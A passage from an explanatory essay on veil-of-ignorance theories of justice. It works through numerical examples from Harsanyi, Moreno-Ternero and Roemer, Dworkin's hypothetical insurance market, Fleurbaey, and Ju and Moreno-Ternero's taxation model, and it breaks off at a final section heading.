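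The observer can't tell these cases apart, because it knows only how well off each person is with each amount of wealth. At ρ = 0.5 it gives Bob a third whether he drinks champagne or has a chronic illness, and at ρ = 2 it gives him 0.59 in either case. So anyone who thinks we should compensate Bob for the illness but not for the champagne will disagree with the observer in one of the two cases, whatever its attitude to risk. The appeal to tastes makes the original result look better only by changing the example. To act on the distinction, the observer would also need to know what causes each person's needs and which causes people are responsible for.

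### Should a utilitarian accept the result?

A utilitarian can reply that Andrea should get more wealth because she gets more welfare from it. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer explain why the observer may agree. She doesn't yet know who she will be, and the worst outcome for her may be having Andrea's abilities but too little wealth to make full use of them. We, looking at the society from outside, consider it a bad outcome when disabled people have less than others.

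Health economists and philosophers have had a similar argument about quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. In an example from *Refined utilitarianism in practice* (2026), two patients could have the same life-extending operation. One would recover completely, while the other would still have a disability, so each of her years would count as 0.7 QALYs. If each would live ten more years, treating the first produces ten QALYs and treating the second seven. A hospital that can treat only one and wants as many QALYs as possible will choose the first.

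The second patient's disability already makes her life worse, and now it also lowers her priority for treatment. According to *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, the philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" for disabled people, and the objection became prominent in the United States after attempts to use QALYs in Oregon failed on antidiscrimination grounds.

In *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (1995), the philosopher Peter Singer and his co-authors addressed the objection by appealing to the veil. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* describes their deliberator as a rational egoist who assumes she is equally likely to be either of two patients when only one can have a life-saving treatment. Treating the first patient gives her an even chance of ten QALYs or none, and treating the second, who is disabled, gives her an even chance of seven or none. She should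 prefer the first policy however cautious she is, because her chance of getting nothing is the same under both. Risk aversion therefore doesn't help the disabled patient when there is only one operation, although it can help Bob when the wealth can be divided. An observer who also cares about how equal people's real chances are might still want the hospital to toss a coin.

Harris rejected this use of the veil. *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, a rejoinder to him, reports that he also rejected the assumption that not all lives are of equal value. The real disagreement is about that assumption, since the egoist prefers the first policy only because someone has already decided that a year of the second patient's life counts as 0.7.

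*The double jeopardy objection to QALYs* (2014) defends the utilitarian's position by arguing that a policy of preferring larger benefits to smaller ones isn't unfair to a patient whose condition allows little improvement. On this view, her situation is a tragedy, but we should direct our outrage at the unfairness of the world.

This is a consistent position, and Moreno-Ternero and Roemer don't refute it. They say that they assume priority for the less able as an axiom, without defending it. But a utilitarian who accepts their observer's divisions may be agreeing with something other than utilitarianism. Neutrality implies that Bob with two units is as well off as Andrea with one. A utilitarian also needs to know how much better off Andrea would be with two units than with one, and neutrality doesn't determine that. Suppose welfare is in fact proportional to wealth for each of them, and both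 have a ρ of 2. A utilitarian would give Andrea everything, while the observer would give Bob the larger share. Neutrality determines how to weight people's utilities, but it doesn't answer the standard objection that the observer's sum isn't a sum of welfare.

### Adding solidarity to impartiality

If justice requires impartiality, and the veil is the right model of impartiality, then justice doesn't seem to require priority for the less able. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer reject that conclusion. In 2004 they were willing to accept the veil as a model of impartiality, but argued that justice must also satisfy a second principle, which the veil violates. By 2008 they had concluded that we should not use the veil to discover what justice requires.

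The philosopher Michael Moehler argues that the veil's impartiality generally doesn't rule out priority for the worse off. Non-prioritarian results come instead, he says in an abstract in Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Impartiality and Prioritarianism* (2016), from the other moral ideals and the information that theories combine with impartiality. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer themselves say they have not proved that every veil violates priority. The table above partly supports Moehler, since the same veil favours Andrea at one level of risk aversion and Bob at another, but it also shows that the veil's impartiality doesn't guarantee priority.

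The second principle they propose is solidarity, the idea that members of a society should share in good and bad fortune. Under one version, if illness makes someone less able, either nobody's wealth changes, or that person gets more and everyone else contributes. The observer with ρ = 0.5 breaks this rule. If Bob starts as able as Andrea, each gets half, but when he falls ill, his share drops to a third and hers rises to two thirds.

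Moreno-Ternero and Roemer show that this version of solidarity implies priority if we also treat equally able people equally. Suppose a rule gave Andrea 0.6 and the less able Bob 0.4, and a cure then made Bob as able as Andrea. Under the illness rule, the cured Bob can get at most 0.4, because otherwise his illness would have reduced his wealth. But the two are now equally able, so each must get 0.5. The rule can't satisfy both requirements, and the same argument excludes any rule that gives the less able person less.

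The argument is valid, but its premise contains most of its conclusion. Anyone who thinks Bob's share should fall when wealth becomes less useful to him will reject this version of solidarity. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer themselves believe that we can derive equality or priority from a theory of justice only if we assume something very close to it in the theory.

Their later theorem uses a version of solidarity in which the original members of a society must all gain, all lose or all stay as they were when newcomers join, with or without extra wealth. This version alone doesn't exclude the observer with ρ = 0.5, who in our example would scale everyone's wealth up or down by the same proportion. So Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's 2005 preprint of *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice* assumes priority separately, in a stronger form. Nobody may have both more wealth and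 more welfare than someone else. Bob therefore gets at least as much wealth as Andrea, who ends up with at least as much welfare as he does.

According to the theorem, the rules that satisfy impartiality, solidarity and this form of priority are exactly those that equalise some index of wealth and welfare. The index can depend on wealth alone, on welfare alone or on both, but must rise whenever both rise. In the published version, *Impartiality, Priority, and Solidarity in the Theory of Justice*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2006) describe priority as a compromise between equal outcomes, which they consider extremely compensatory, and a "needs-blind" equality of resources.

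The next table applies three possible indices to our example, using the same scale for welfare as before. It also shows what happens if Bob needs 99 times as much wealth as Andrea.

| What the rule equalises | Bob's share if he needs twice as much | Bob's share if he needs 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wealth plus welfare | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Welfare | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The choice of index makes little difference in the first case but a large one in the second. Equalizing welfare leaves Andrea with 1% of the wealth, while equalizing the sum of wealth and welfare never gives Bob more than two thirds of it, however great his needs. The theorem permits all three rules, so a society that accepts every axiom still has to decide how much it owes to its least able members.

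In this example, some of these rules give the same division as Harsanyi's. If ρ is at least 1, the observer's division equalises the index wealth^(1/ρ) × welfare^(1−1/ρ). The index puts all its weight on wealth at ρ = 1, weights wealth and welfare equally at ρ = 2, and shifts further towards welfare as ρ grows. This result follows from the formula above and is not part of Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's theorem. A cautious observer and a believer in solidarity can therefore agree on what Bob should get, but for different reasons.

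### What solidarity costs

If a rule gives Bob more than utilitarianism does, total welfare is lower, and sometimes fewer people survive. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer discuss rescuers with limited time after an earthquake. For illustration, suppose they have six hours, and each hour adds 15 percentage points to Andrea's chance of survival but only 7.5 points to Bob's, because he is more badly trapped. If they spend all six hours on Andrea, the expected number of survivors is 0.9. If they spend three hours on each, it is 0.675. To give both the same chance, they must spend two hours on Andrea and four on Bob, and the expected number falls to 0.6.

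Priority permits anything from equal time to equal chances, but not giving Andrea six hours. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer say the case for applying it depends on whether the aim is to be fair to each victim or to save as many people as possible. They accept that an army doctor on a battlefield may leave badly wounded soldiers untreated, because the army aims to return as many soldiers as possible to the fight. A utilitarian would ask why rescuers shouldn't also try to save as many people as they can, and no answer follows from the axioms.

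The model also leaves out much of what makes redistribution difficult. It divides a fixed amount of wealth, so nobody works less because of a transfer, and it doesn't include people's attitudes to risk. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer say a full theory would have to include both risk and effort, but that deriving one formally would be immensely difficult.

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer are most concerned about the damage to the project of deriving equality from premises that almost everyone accepts. Solidarity conflicts with self-interest, since a selfish person has no reason to give money to a neighbour who has fallen ill. The conflict might disappear over a longer period if Andrea helps Bob today because he or his descendants may help her or hers later. Solidarity would then be a kind of insurance, which deliberators could choose for selfish reasons. They doubt that this would rescue the veil-of-ignorance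 argument, because self-interested people who are not very averse to risk don't always insure themselves against bad outcomes.

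## What does Dworkin's insurance market choose?

Dworkin asked how much insurance people would buy against disability and low earnings if they all had the same money and faced the same odds. He used the answer to decide how much the lucky should pay the unlucky through taxes. In Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's formal version, Bob gets one third of the wealth and Andrea gets two thirds, even though the scheme sounds good for Bob. If people insure against low earning power instead, full cover can leave high earners worse off than low earners.

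### An auction and a test for envy

*What Is Equality?* (Dworkin 1981) compares equality of welfare with equality of resources. Under equality of welfare, a society transfers resources until no further transfer would make people's welfare more equal. Under equality of resources, it stops when no further transfer would make their shares of the total resources more equal. Dworkin prefers equality of resources, partly because equalising welfare would give more to people with expensive tastes.

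He then has to explain when two people who own different things have equal shares. In the second part of the article, he imagines shipwreck survivors on a desert island who each get the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for the island's land and goods. When the auction ends, nobody would swap their bundle for anyone else's, because they could have bid for that bundle instead. Dworkin calls this condition the envy test, although it doesn't depend on how people feel. Course notes from Pomona College give the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan, which could count as equal to a large ranch in Wyoming because a bundle's value depends on what other people would bid for it.

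Once the islanders start to work and trade, some lose crops or fall ill, and the test is no longer met. Dworkin's response depends on the kind of luck involved. Option luck is how a gamble turns out when the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. If two islanders make the same bet and one loses, the loser has no claim on the winner. Any other luck is brute luck. Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck, because an islander who could have insured against a flood but spent the money on something else has taken a gamble.

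Nobody can buy insurance against a condition they were born with, so Dworkin asks what people would have bought if they could.

### What the buyers know

For disability, Dworkin supposes that everyone has the same chance of becoming disabled and nobody knows who will be. We would then estimate how much insurance the average person would buy, collect the premiums as taxes, and pay the benefit to everyone who has the disability.

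The policy against low earnings instead pays out when someone lacks the opportunity to earn a chosen level of income, as Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) explains. The buyers know their talents, ambitions and attitudes to risk, and how many people will earn each level of income. They do not know how much their own talents will earn, and assume they have the same chance as anyone else of ending up at each level.

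Dworkin could also have hidden the choosers' talents from them, as Rawls did. He thought this would leave them unable to choose, because people cannot separate their ambitions from their talents. Someone who doesn't know that she is musical can hardly know whether she wants to be a pianist, so she has no idea what kind of life she is insuring or how much money she would need for it.

In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), Dworkin used hypothetical insurance to discuss health care and unemployment. Clayton notes in his review of the book that Dworkin also extended it to inheritance, where it supports a progressive tax.

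### A market in two contracts

The souls in Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's model know their attitude to risk but not their ability to turn wealth into welfare, because Dworkin holds people responsible for their attitudes to risk but not for their talents. This makes the souls' market closer to Dworkin's disability insurance than to his earnings insurance, whose buyers know their talents.

Bob still needs twice as much wealth as Andrea to reach the same welfare. Both have the utility function √*W*. The market works as follows:

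1. There are two souls, α and β. In state 1, α becomes Andrea and β becomes Bob. In state 2, they become each other's person. State 1 is what really happens, but each soul gives both states a probability of one half.
2. The souls trade two contracts. One pays its holder $1 in state 1, and the other pays its holder $1 in state 2. A soul that sells a contract has to make the payment.
3. The souls have equal purchasing power, which Moreno-Ternero and Roemer set at zero. A soul can therefore buy contracts for one state only by selling contracts for the other.
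4. Prices adjust until the souls want to buy exactly as many of each contract as they want to sell.

Suppose Andrea and Bob would have $45 each without the market. The contracts turn out to have equal prices, so if α buys *x* contracts for state 1, it must sell *x* contracts for state 2. Its expected utility is then

½√(45 + *x*) + ½√((45 − *x*)/2).

The second term contains a further division by two because α judges everything from Andrea's point of view, and a dollar does as much for Bob as 50 cents does for her. If *a* is Andrea's final wealth and *b* is Bob's, a small increase in *a* adds utility in proportion to 1/√*a*, and the same increase in *b* adds utility in proportion to 1/√(2*b*). These are equal when *a* = 2*b*, so α buys 15 contracts, which leaves it with $60 if it becomes Andrea and $30 if it becomes Bob.

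Soul β judges from Bob's point of view but arrives at the same two amounts. It therefore wants to sell the 15 contracts for state 1 that α wants to buy, and buy the 15 for state 2 that α wants to sell. When state 1 occurs, β becomes Bob and has to pay Andrea $15.

In effect, both souls have insured against becoming Andrea without enough money to use her abilities. The trade raises α's expected utility from 5.73 to 5.81, and β's from 8.10 to 8.22 on a scale that measures wealth by what it does for Bob. Bob's welfare, measured by the wealth Andrea would need to be as well off, falls from $22.50 to $15, while hers rises from $45 to $60.

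The final split does not depend on who owned what at the start. If Andrea started with $30 and Bob with $60, they would be equally well off before the trade, and the market would move $30 from Bob to Andrea.

This is also the division that Harsanyi's observer chose when risk aversion ρ was 0.5. The souls face the same even odds as the observer and have the same attitude to risk, so the market maximises the same sum. The previous section's results therefore apply to the market at every ρ, and Bob gets more than half the wealth only if ρ is above 1.

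Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, proves more generally that a perfect insurance market divides people's goods so as to maximise the sum of their utilities, however luck turns out. The proof assumes that people are identical before luck strikes and that each extra unit of goods never adds more utility than the one before. He also notes that Roemer had shown in *Equality of Talent* (1985) and again in 2002 that Dworkin's scheme has more to do with utilitarianism than with equality of resources.

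### Is this really insurance?

Dworkin could say that Bob has bought the opposite of insurance, a contract that pays people for being able. Dworkin asked how much cover people would buy against disability, and that amount can't be less than zero. If we ban contracts like Bob's and start Andrea and Bob with $45 each, neither soul buys anything. Bob then keeps his $45, which is enough to pass Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's test of priority for the less able.

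The ban protects Bob from having to pay Andrea, but it gives him no compensation for his disability. Dworkin would also have to justify the ban. If a fair policy is whatever people would choose with equal means and equal odds, a choice to have less money when disabled seems to count as much as a choice to have more.

A better reply is that the souls would insure fully against a disability that only adds a fixed expense. But this does not help people whose condition makes each extra dollar less useful, and they may be among the worst off.

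### When talent means earning power

Now suppose that everyone gets the same benefit from consumption, but some people can produce more than others. This example comes from neither Dworkin nor Roemer. A high earner produces two units of consumption for each unit of work, and a low earner produces one. Both have the utility function ln *c* − ℓ²/2, where *c* is consumption and ℓ is work, so each additional unit of work is more unpleasant than the last. Deliberators have an even chance of being either person.

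Without insurance, each person works one unit. The high earner consumes 2 and the low earner consumes 1.

With full insurance, the deliberators choose the arrangement with the highest expected utility. Extra consumption adds utility at the rate 1/*c* for either person, so the deliberators give both the same consumption. Extra work reduces utility at the rate ℓ and produces the person's wage, so the high earner should work 2/*c* units and the low earner 1/*c*. Together they produce 4/*c* + 1/*c* = 5/*c*, which must equal their combined consumption of 2*c*. This gives *c*² = 2.5, so each consumes about 1.58.

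The table compares full insurance with smaller payments from the high earner to the low earner. In every row, both earners choose how much to work once they know the payment.

| Payment | High earner's work | High earner's consumption | High earner's utility | Low earner's work | Low earner's consumption | Low earner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
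| 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 1.13 | −0.26 |
| 0.49 | 1.13 | 1.77 | −0.07 | 0.78 | 1.27 | −0.07 |
| 0.95 (full insurance) | 1.26 | 1.58 | −0.34 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 0.26 |

Under full insurance, the high earner works twice as much as the low earner for the same consumption. She would prefer to swap places with him, so the envy test fails in the opposite direction from before.

The deliberators reason in the same way as the souls who favoured Andrea. They give more wealth to the person who gets more welfare from it, which is why Andrea receives a larger share. They also assign more work to the person who produces more, so the high earner works a longer day.

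### The slavery of the talented

Dworkin saw this problem and called it the slavery of the talented. He first considers treating talents as part of the island's resources and auctioning people's labour along with the land. Everyone could then bid for a talented person's time, so she would have to pay a high price for it herself or let others decide how she used it. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2021) gives the example of someone who could be a highly productive computer programmer but would rather be a philosopher. Other people would want her to program if they owned her time, and she would have to program to pay for it if she bought it herself.

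Arneson (1989) draws the same conclusion about two people who differ only in talent. If society treats talents as resources to be shared equally, the more talented person is far less able to achieve her life plan. This would be a poor kind of equality, since neither person chose their talents.

Full insurance has a similar effect, because the high earner's payment depends on what she could earn. Suppose she moves to a job she prefers, where she produces only one unit of consumption per unit of work. If she still owed 0.95, she would work 1.58 units and keep 0.63. If she owed 0.25, she would work 1.13 units and keep 0.88, which is much closer to what she would have without insurance.

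Dworkin expects people to buy modest cover. Suppose one person in ten can earn $500,000 and the rest can earn $50,000. A policy that guarantees everyone $500,000 before premiums has to pay $450,000 each to nine in every ten people, so each person owes a premium of $405,000 and ends up with $95,000. Anyone who can earn $500,000 must take a job that pays nearly that much just to afford her premium.

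Insurance against poverty is a better bargain. If one person in ten can earn only $10,000 and the rest can earn $50,000, a guarantee of $30,000 costs each person $2,000. Someone able to earn $50,000 can afford that in almost any job, and the benefit makes a great difference to whoever needs it.

This shows why people would want modest cover, but not that they would stop there. In the table, the average of the two utilities rises with every increase in the payment, from −0.15 without insurance to −0.04 with full insurance. The worst position also improves, because the fully insured high earner, at −0.34, is better off than the uninsured low earner, at −0.50. Neither a deliberator who maximises expected utility nor one who uses maximin would choose the payment of 0.25. The first would buy full insurance and accept the risk of becoming the high earner. The second would choose the payment of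 0.49, where both people are equally well off.

Dworkin can reply that the utility function counts how much people work but not whether they like their jobs. His buyers know their talents and ambitions, so a buyer who wants to be a philosopher can refuse a policy that might force her to program. His decision not to hide talents matters here, because buyers who knew nothing about the work they wanted could not decide how much to value the freedom to choose it.

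Modest cover is also more practical, because insurers can see what people earn more easily than what they could earn. Under full insurance, the low earner produces 0.63. The high earner could produce the same amount with 0.32 units of work and claim the benefit, which would raise her utility from −0.34 to 0.41. When the payment is only 0.25, pretending to be a low earner would give her 0.03, compared with 0.06 if she is honest. Modest cover therefore works even if the insurer cannot observe talent. But this argument concerns how much insurance a real government can provide, while Dworkin meant his hypothetical market to determine how much it should aim for.

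*Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) denies that an auction of labour would enslave the talented in particular, or that they would envy the untalented. It concludes that by departing from the envy test, Dworkin allows an inequality between the two groups that egalitarians cannot justify. The table partly supports this complaint, because with a payment of 0.25 the high earner still has more consumption and utility than the low earner, who never had the option of a well-paid job.

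### Prospects and results

Fleurbaey's main objection to the scheme is that people choose insurance before they know their luck, but have to live with the results afterwards. In a well-functioning insurance market, nobody's prospects could improve without making someone else's worse, but the unlucky may still get an unfair result. Soul β was glad to sell its contracts, but would regret the sale as soon as it learned that it was Bob.

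Fleurbaey imagines an evaluator who knows everything, including who will be unlucky. She would see that some people who take risks are acting against their own interests because they don't know what will happen. We lack her knowledge, but we often know how many people will be lucky and how many unlucky. If she cares only about the distribution of outcomes, not who gets which outcome, we can tell how she would rank policies. Fleurbaey concludes that we should rank them the same way, by how people's lives actually turn out. He thinks prospects matter only through their effect on how well those lives go.

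On this view, insurance works well against losses of replaceable property. Suppose two people have $100 each and know that a fire will cost one of them $40. If they insure each other, each ends up with $80, and since money is equally useful to both, they are equally well off. But if an accident would make money less useful to its victim, people may prefer to have more money if they stay healthy, so the market can leave the victim with both poorer health and less money. Fleurbaey therefore thinks we can trust insurance against fire and theft but not against accidents or a lack of talent, and he expects governments will have to make some minimum cover compulsory.

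Fleurbaey also rejects Dworkin's view of option luck. A gambler may be responsible for liking risk, but he doesn't want to lose, so Fleurbaey sees no reason to hold him responsible for the loss. The consequences can also be far out of proportion to the choice, as when a motorcyclist takes off his helmet for a moment to feel the wind and ends up in a coma. Dworkin answers that if winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and even the losers would miss out on the kind of life they preferred.

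Fleurbaey proposes two rules that respond to people's choices without holding them responsible for luck. Conditional equality gives priority to whoever would be worst off if everyone had made the same choices, such as those of the most cautious people. Egalitarian equivalence measures how much each person would have needed to end up as well off as they actually are, given average luck and the same starting circumstances as everyone else, and gives priority to the person with the lowest amount.

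In his example, 40% of people inherit money and the rest inherit nothing. If each inheritance is $100,000, sharing them equally gives everyone $40,000. Half of the people keep their money safe and the other half invest it. Three quarters of the investors double their money and the rest lose everything. Conditional equality does not change these results, because every investor could have kept $40,000 by not investing. Egalitarian equivalence pools the investors' money, so each investor has $60,000, while the cautious keep their $40,000.

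Conditional equality therefore treats these investors much as Dworkin would, and differs from his view mainly on disability. Andrea and Bob have the same attitude to risk and neither has made a bad choice, so both of Fleurbaey's rules would make them equally well off. Bob would get $60 of the $90 they share and Andrea would get $30, which reverses the result of the insurance market.

### What Dworkin can say in reply

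Fleurbaey considers one defence of insurance. People live with uncertainty for years, and someone who enjoys a risky life may be better off for having been free to choose it, even if it ends badly. This is a reason not to force full insurance on mountaineers. But it doesn't apply to hypothetical insurance, because Bob never enjoyed the good prospects that his soul bought for him before he was born.

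Dworkin could also reject the argument about the evaluator because it assumes that she cares only about results. Someone who thinks that people should face fair odds would want her to consider the odds too. If ten people freely enter a fair raffle, it doesn't become unfair because somebody already knows who will win. But Bob never entered a raffle, and Pomona College's notes raise the related objection that hypothetical insurance can't turn brute luck into option luck for someone who never had the option.

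Dworkin's position is stronger if we treat the insurance market only as a measure of how much people owe one another, not as something Bob agreed to. We need a way to decide how much of a society's wealth should go to compensation, because equal welfare can require almost all of it. Dworkin argues that no amount of money could make someone born blind equal in physical resources to someone who can see. He sets a limit on compensation by asking how much people would set aside if any of them could end up blind, which takes into account both the blind person's needs and everyone else's plans.

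Dworkin also denies that he was trying to remove every effect of bad luck. *How Much Redistribution Should There Be?* (Markovits 2003) quotes his statement in *Sovereign Virtue* that the aim is "only to mitigate it", and notes that he accepted that talented people would still have higher incomes after redistribution. Markovits points out that it is unclear whether Dworkin saw this limit as a practical concession or as part of what equality means. If it is only a practical concession, Dworkin agrees with Fleurbaey about the ideal but disagrees about how close we can get to it.

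A limit on compensation still doesn't explain why Bob should pay Andrea. To avoid that result, Dworkin can ban contracts that pay people for being able, or argue that people are more cautious about disability than the square-root function implies. Either reply could be right, but neither follows from giving everyone equal purchasing power and equal odds.

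## Does the rule change with what deliberators know about themselves?

Harsanyi, Rawls and Dworkin differ in so many ways that we can't isolate the effect of self-knowledge by comparing their conclusions. Instead, we can keep the people and their wealth fixed and change only what they know about themselves. In the example below, this changes Bob's share.

### Three levels of self-knowledge

Andrea and Bob each start with half a unit of wealth, and Bob still needs twice as much as Andrea to reach the same welfare. One is bold, with square-root utility (ρ = 0.5), and the other is cautious, with logarithmic utility (ρ = 1). The shares below are calculations for this example, using Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's model of Dworkin's insurance market.

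Suppose first that the souls know their abilities. Andrea's soul knows that it will become Andrea, so a contract that pays only if it becomes Bob is worthless to it. Likewise, Bob's soul gains nothing from a contract that pays only if it becomes Andrea. Both want to be paid in the state they know will happen, and neither will promise to pay in it, so they don't trade and each keeps half.

Suppose each soul knows its attitude to risk but has an even chance of becoming Andrea or Bob. In one state, the cautious soul becomes Bob and the bold soul becomes Andrea. In the other, they swap. Let a unit of wealth in the first state cost *p* times as much as a unit in the second. Each soul starts with half a unit in each state, so its budget is (*p* + 1)/2.

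1. A soul with logarithmic utility and even odds spends half its budget on each state. The cautious soul therefore buys (*p* + 1)/(4*p*) units for the state in which it becomes Bob.
2. For the bold soul, a little more wealth adds utility in proportion to 1/√*A* if it becomes Andrea with *A* units, and 1/√(2*B*) if it becomes Bob with *B* units. It trades until the ratio of these rates equals the price, which gives *B* = *p*²*A*/2. Its budget then allows it *A* = (*p* + 1)/(*p*(*p* + 2)).
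3. In the first state, the cautious soul's wealth as Bob and the bold soul's wealth as Andrea must add up to one unit. This gives 3*p*² + *p* − 6 = 0, so *p* is about 1.257.

If Bob is the cautious one, the market gives him about 0.449 and Andrea 0.551. If Andrea is the cautious one, which is the second state, the same market gives Bob about 0.436.

At equal prices, the cautious soul would not trade, while the bold soul would want twice as much wealth if it becomes Andrea as if it becomes Bob. The bold soul therefore has to offer better terms, and the cautious soul agrees to give up 0.051 units if it becomes Bob in return for 0.064 units if it becomes Andrea.

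Finally, if the souls know neither their abilities nor their attitudes to risk, we can use the averaging procedure from the discussion of Harsanyi's observer. Bob would get one third under the bold attitude and half under the cautious one, so he gets the average, 5/12, or about 0.417.

| What the souls know about themselves | Bob's share if he is cautious | Bob's share if Andrea is cautious |
|---|---|---|
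| Ability and attitude to risk | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Attitude to risk only | 0.449 | 0.436 |
| Neither | 0.417 | 0.417 |

### What the table does not show

Bob doesn't always do worse when the veil hides more. Hiding ability reduces his wealth here because neither person is very cautious. If both had a ρ of 2, he would get half if the souls knew their abilities and 0.59 if they didn't. If both had logarithmic utility, he would get half at every level.

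The last row changes the procedure as well as the information. Dworkin's market requires souls to know their attitudes to risk, so we had to replace it with averaging. An onlooker who doesn't know which person is cautious might instead average the two market results, 0.449 and 0.436, which would give Bob about 0.442. The further drop to 0.417 comes from switching procedures.

The starting shares also matter once the souls' attitudes to risk differ. If Andrea owned everything at the start, Bob would end up with 0.390 if he were cautious and 0.5 if he were bold, which reverses the order in the table. If the souls knew their abilities, Bob would keep whatever he started with, even if that were nothing.

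### Hiding talent and attitude to risk together

Hiding both facts doesn't protect Bob in this example, but it leads to equality in a model of taxation. *Taxation behind the veil of ignorance* (Ju and Moreno-Ternero, 2021) assumes that inborn talent alone determines a person's income. The government has to raise a fixed sum for a public good that benefits everyone equally. It can't pay subsidies or tax anyone more than they earn.

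Suppose Andrea, Bob and a third person, Cat, earn 0, 40 and 80 in some order, and the government needs to raise 60. A head tax charges everyone the same amount, or all they have if they can't pay that much. A flat tax charges everyone the same rate. A levelling tax makes after-tax incomes as equal as possible without subsidies.

| Tax | Left to the person who earns 0 | Left to the person who earns 40 | Left to the person who earns 80 |
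|---|---|---|---|
| Head tax | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Flat tax | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Levelling tax | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Ju and Moreno-Ternero regard the levelling tax as Rawls's difference principle applied to this model. In the table, the worst-off person has nothing under any of the taxes, so maximin alone can't choose between them. Ju and Moreno-Ternero note that the levelling tax is best when maximin is extended to break ties by comparing the next worst off.

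Their observer knows neither whose attitude to risk she will have nor which income she will earn. She follows Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, so when she imagines being Andrea she adopts Andrea's attitude to risk. The assumptions are that her chance of having a particular person's attitude to risk doesn't depend on who earns which income, and that anyone whose attitude she might have is equally likely to earn each income. So if she has Andrea's attitude to risk, her income could be 0, 40 or 80.

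Ju and Moreno-Ternero also require that the observer, on learning her identity and income, have no reason to revise the tax. Among the taxes that meet this condition, she chooses the one that is best for her behind the veil. The proof relies on a narrower kind of revision than this wording suggests. Read literally, the condition would rule out every tax in our example, because someone who learns that she earns 80 would like the person who earns 40 to pay more.

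Suppose Andrea learns that she earns 40 but doesn't know what Bob and Cat earn. Under some tax scheme, she would pay 10 if Bob earns 80 and 30 if Cat does. If these cases are equally likely and she is risk-averse, she would rather pay 20 for certain. The government can arrange this by collecting 40 from whoever earns 80, which still raises 60 in total. So she would revise any scheme in which her tax depends on which of the other incomes goes to Bob and which to Cat.

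The next step uses the person who earns nothing. Suppose Cat earns 0, Andrea earns 40 and Bob earns 80, and then Andrea and Cat swap incomes. Bob's income hasn't changed, so his tax can't change either. Andrea now earns nothing and so pays nothing, which means Cat must pay what Andrea paid before. Repeating such swaps shows that the tax on each income must be the same whoever earns it.

Utilitarian taxes often break this rule. Suppose all three people have square-root utility, but Andrea's utility counts for √2 times as much as the others', a weight that Harsanyi's argument permits. A utilitarian who taxes Andrea and Bob then leaves her with twice as much income as him. Suppose the tax must raise 60 in total. If Bob earns 80 and Andrea earns 40, he pays 60. If Cat earns the 40 instead, he pays 50. Bob's tax depends on whether the other earner is Andrea or Cat, so the observer rejects the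 scheme.

Ju and Moreno-Ternero's general proof against utilitarian taxes needs a case in which everyone pays some tax and has some income left. Elsewhere in the paper they assume that somebody earns nothing, which rules this case out. The proof therefore applies only when everyone earns something, though our example shows that the same problem can arise when somebody doesn't.

### Why the observer levels incomes

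Once everyone with the same income pays the same tax, the observer only has to choose how much to leave the person who earns 40 and the person who earns 80. She might have anyone's attitude to risk at either income, so she judges both amounts with the same average of people's utility functions. Everyone in the model is averse to risk, so an extra dollar adds less to this average the more money a person already has. The observer can therefore do better by moving money from the person with more left after tax to the person with less, until both have 30.

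Harsanyi's undetermined weights don't change this result. Counting Andrea's utility twice moves the average closer to her utility function, but the average still applies to every income, and a dollar is still worth more to whoever has less.

This reasoning is closer to utilitarianism than the result suggests. The observer still maximises expected utility, and if everyone had the same utility function and the same weight, the levelling tax would be the utilitarian tax. Ju and Moreno-Ternero reject taxes that treat people with equal incomes differently because of their utility functions or weights, but they don't reject the utilitarian rule as a whole.

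Risk aversion is essential. The three people have 60 left between them under each tax, so an observer who cared only about the average would be indifferent between the taxes.

Unlike in the earlier example of insurance against low earning power, taxes in this model don't affect how many hours people work or how much they earn. Ju and Moreno-Ternero simplified the model this way to study what impartiality requires apart from incentives, and they leave the harder case to later research.

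They do consider what would happen if the government could pay subsidies. If each person's subsidy were capped, the observer would equalise incomes as far as the cap allowed. Without a cap, everyone would have the same income, 20 in our example.

### When talent and temperament go together

The result fails if talent and attitude to risk are perfectly correlated. Suppose Andrea always earns 80, Bob always earns 40 and Cat always earns nothing. The observer doesn't know which of them she will be, but she knows that if she has Andrea's attitude to risk, she will also have Andrea's income. She then maximises a weighted sum of each person's utility from their own income after tax, as Harsanyi's observer did. If Andrea's utility again counts for √2 times as much, Andrea keeps 40 and Bob keeps 20, although Bob earned less. Ju and Moreno-Ternero suspect that a partial correlation would have similar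 results, but they don't prove it.

They defend independence as a feature of an ideal society, in which people are free to develop any attitude to risk whatever talents they were born with. For example, they imagine a society that has removed the obstacles facing someone who can't walk, so that she can develop any attitude other people can. The ideal is attractive, but it puts part of a theory of justice into the description of the veil. If growing up poor makes people cautious, an observer who assumes independence isn't choosing a tax for the society those people live in.

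The result also doesn't resolve Roemer's challenge about disability. One of Ju and Moreno-Ternero's axioms, talent irrelevance, implies that an extra dollar adds the same utility for a low earner and a high earner who have the same after-tax income and attitude to risk. This is plausible if talent means earning power, but if talent means the ability to turn wealth into welfare, the axiom removes the whole difference between Andrea and Bob.

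Their example of dividing one unit of wealth illustrates the axiom. Suppose the observer could have either attitude to risk and either ability, with all four combinations equally likely. The bold attitude favours giving Bob one third, and the cautious one favours giving him half. If the observer maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, Bob's share falls between these and again depends on the weights. He still gets less than half, even though the veil hides both facts and lets them vary independently. The levelling tax depends on everyone getting the same benefit from a dollar, as well as on how much the observer doesn't know.

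### What happens when people learn who they are

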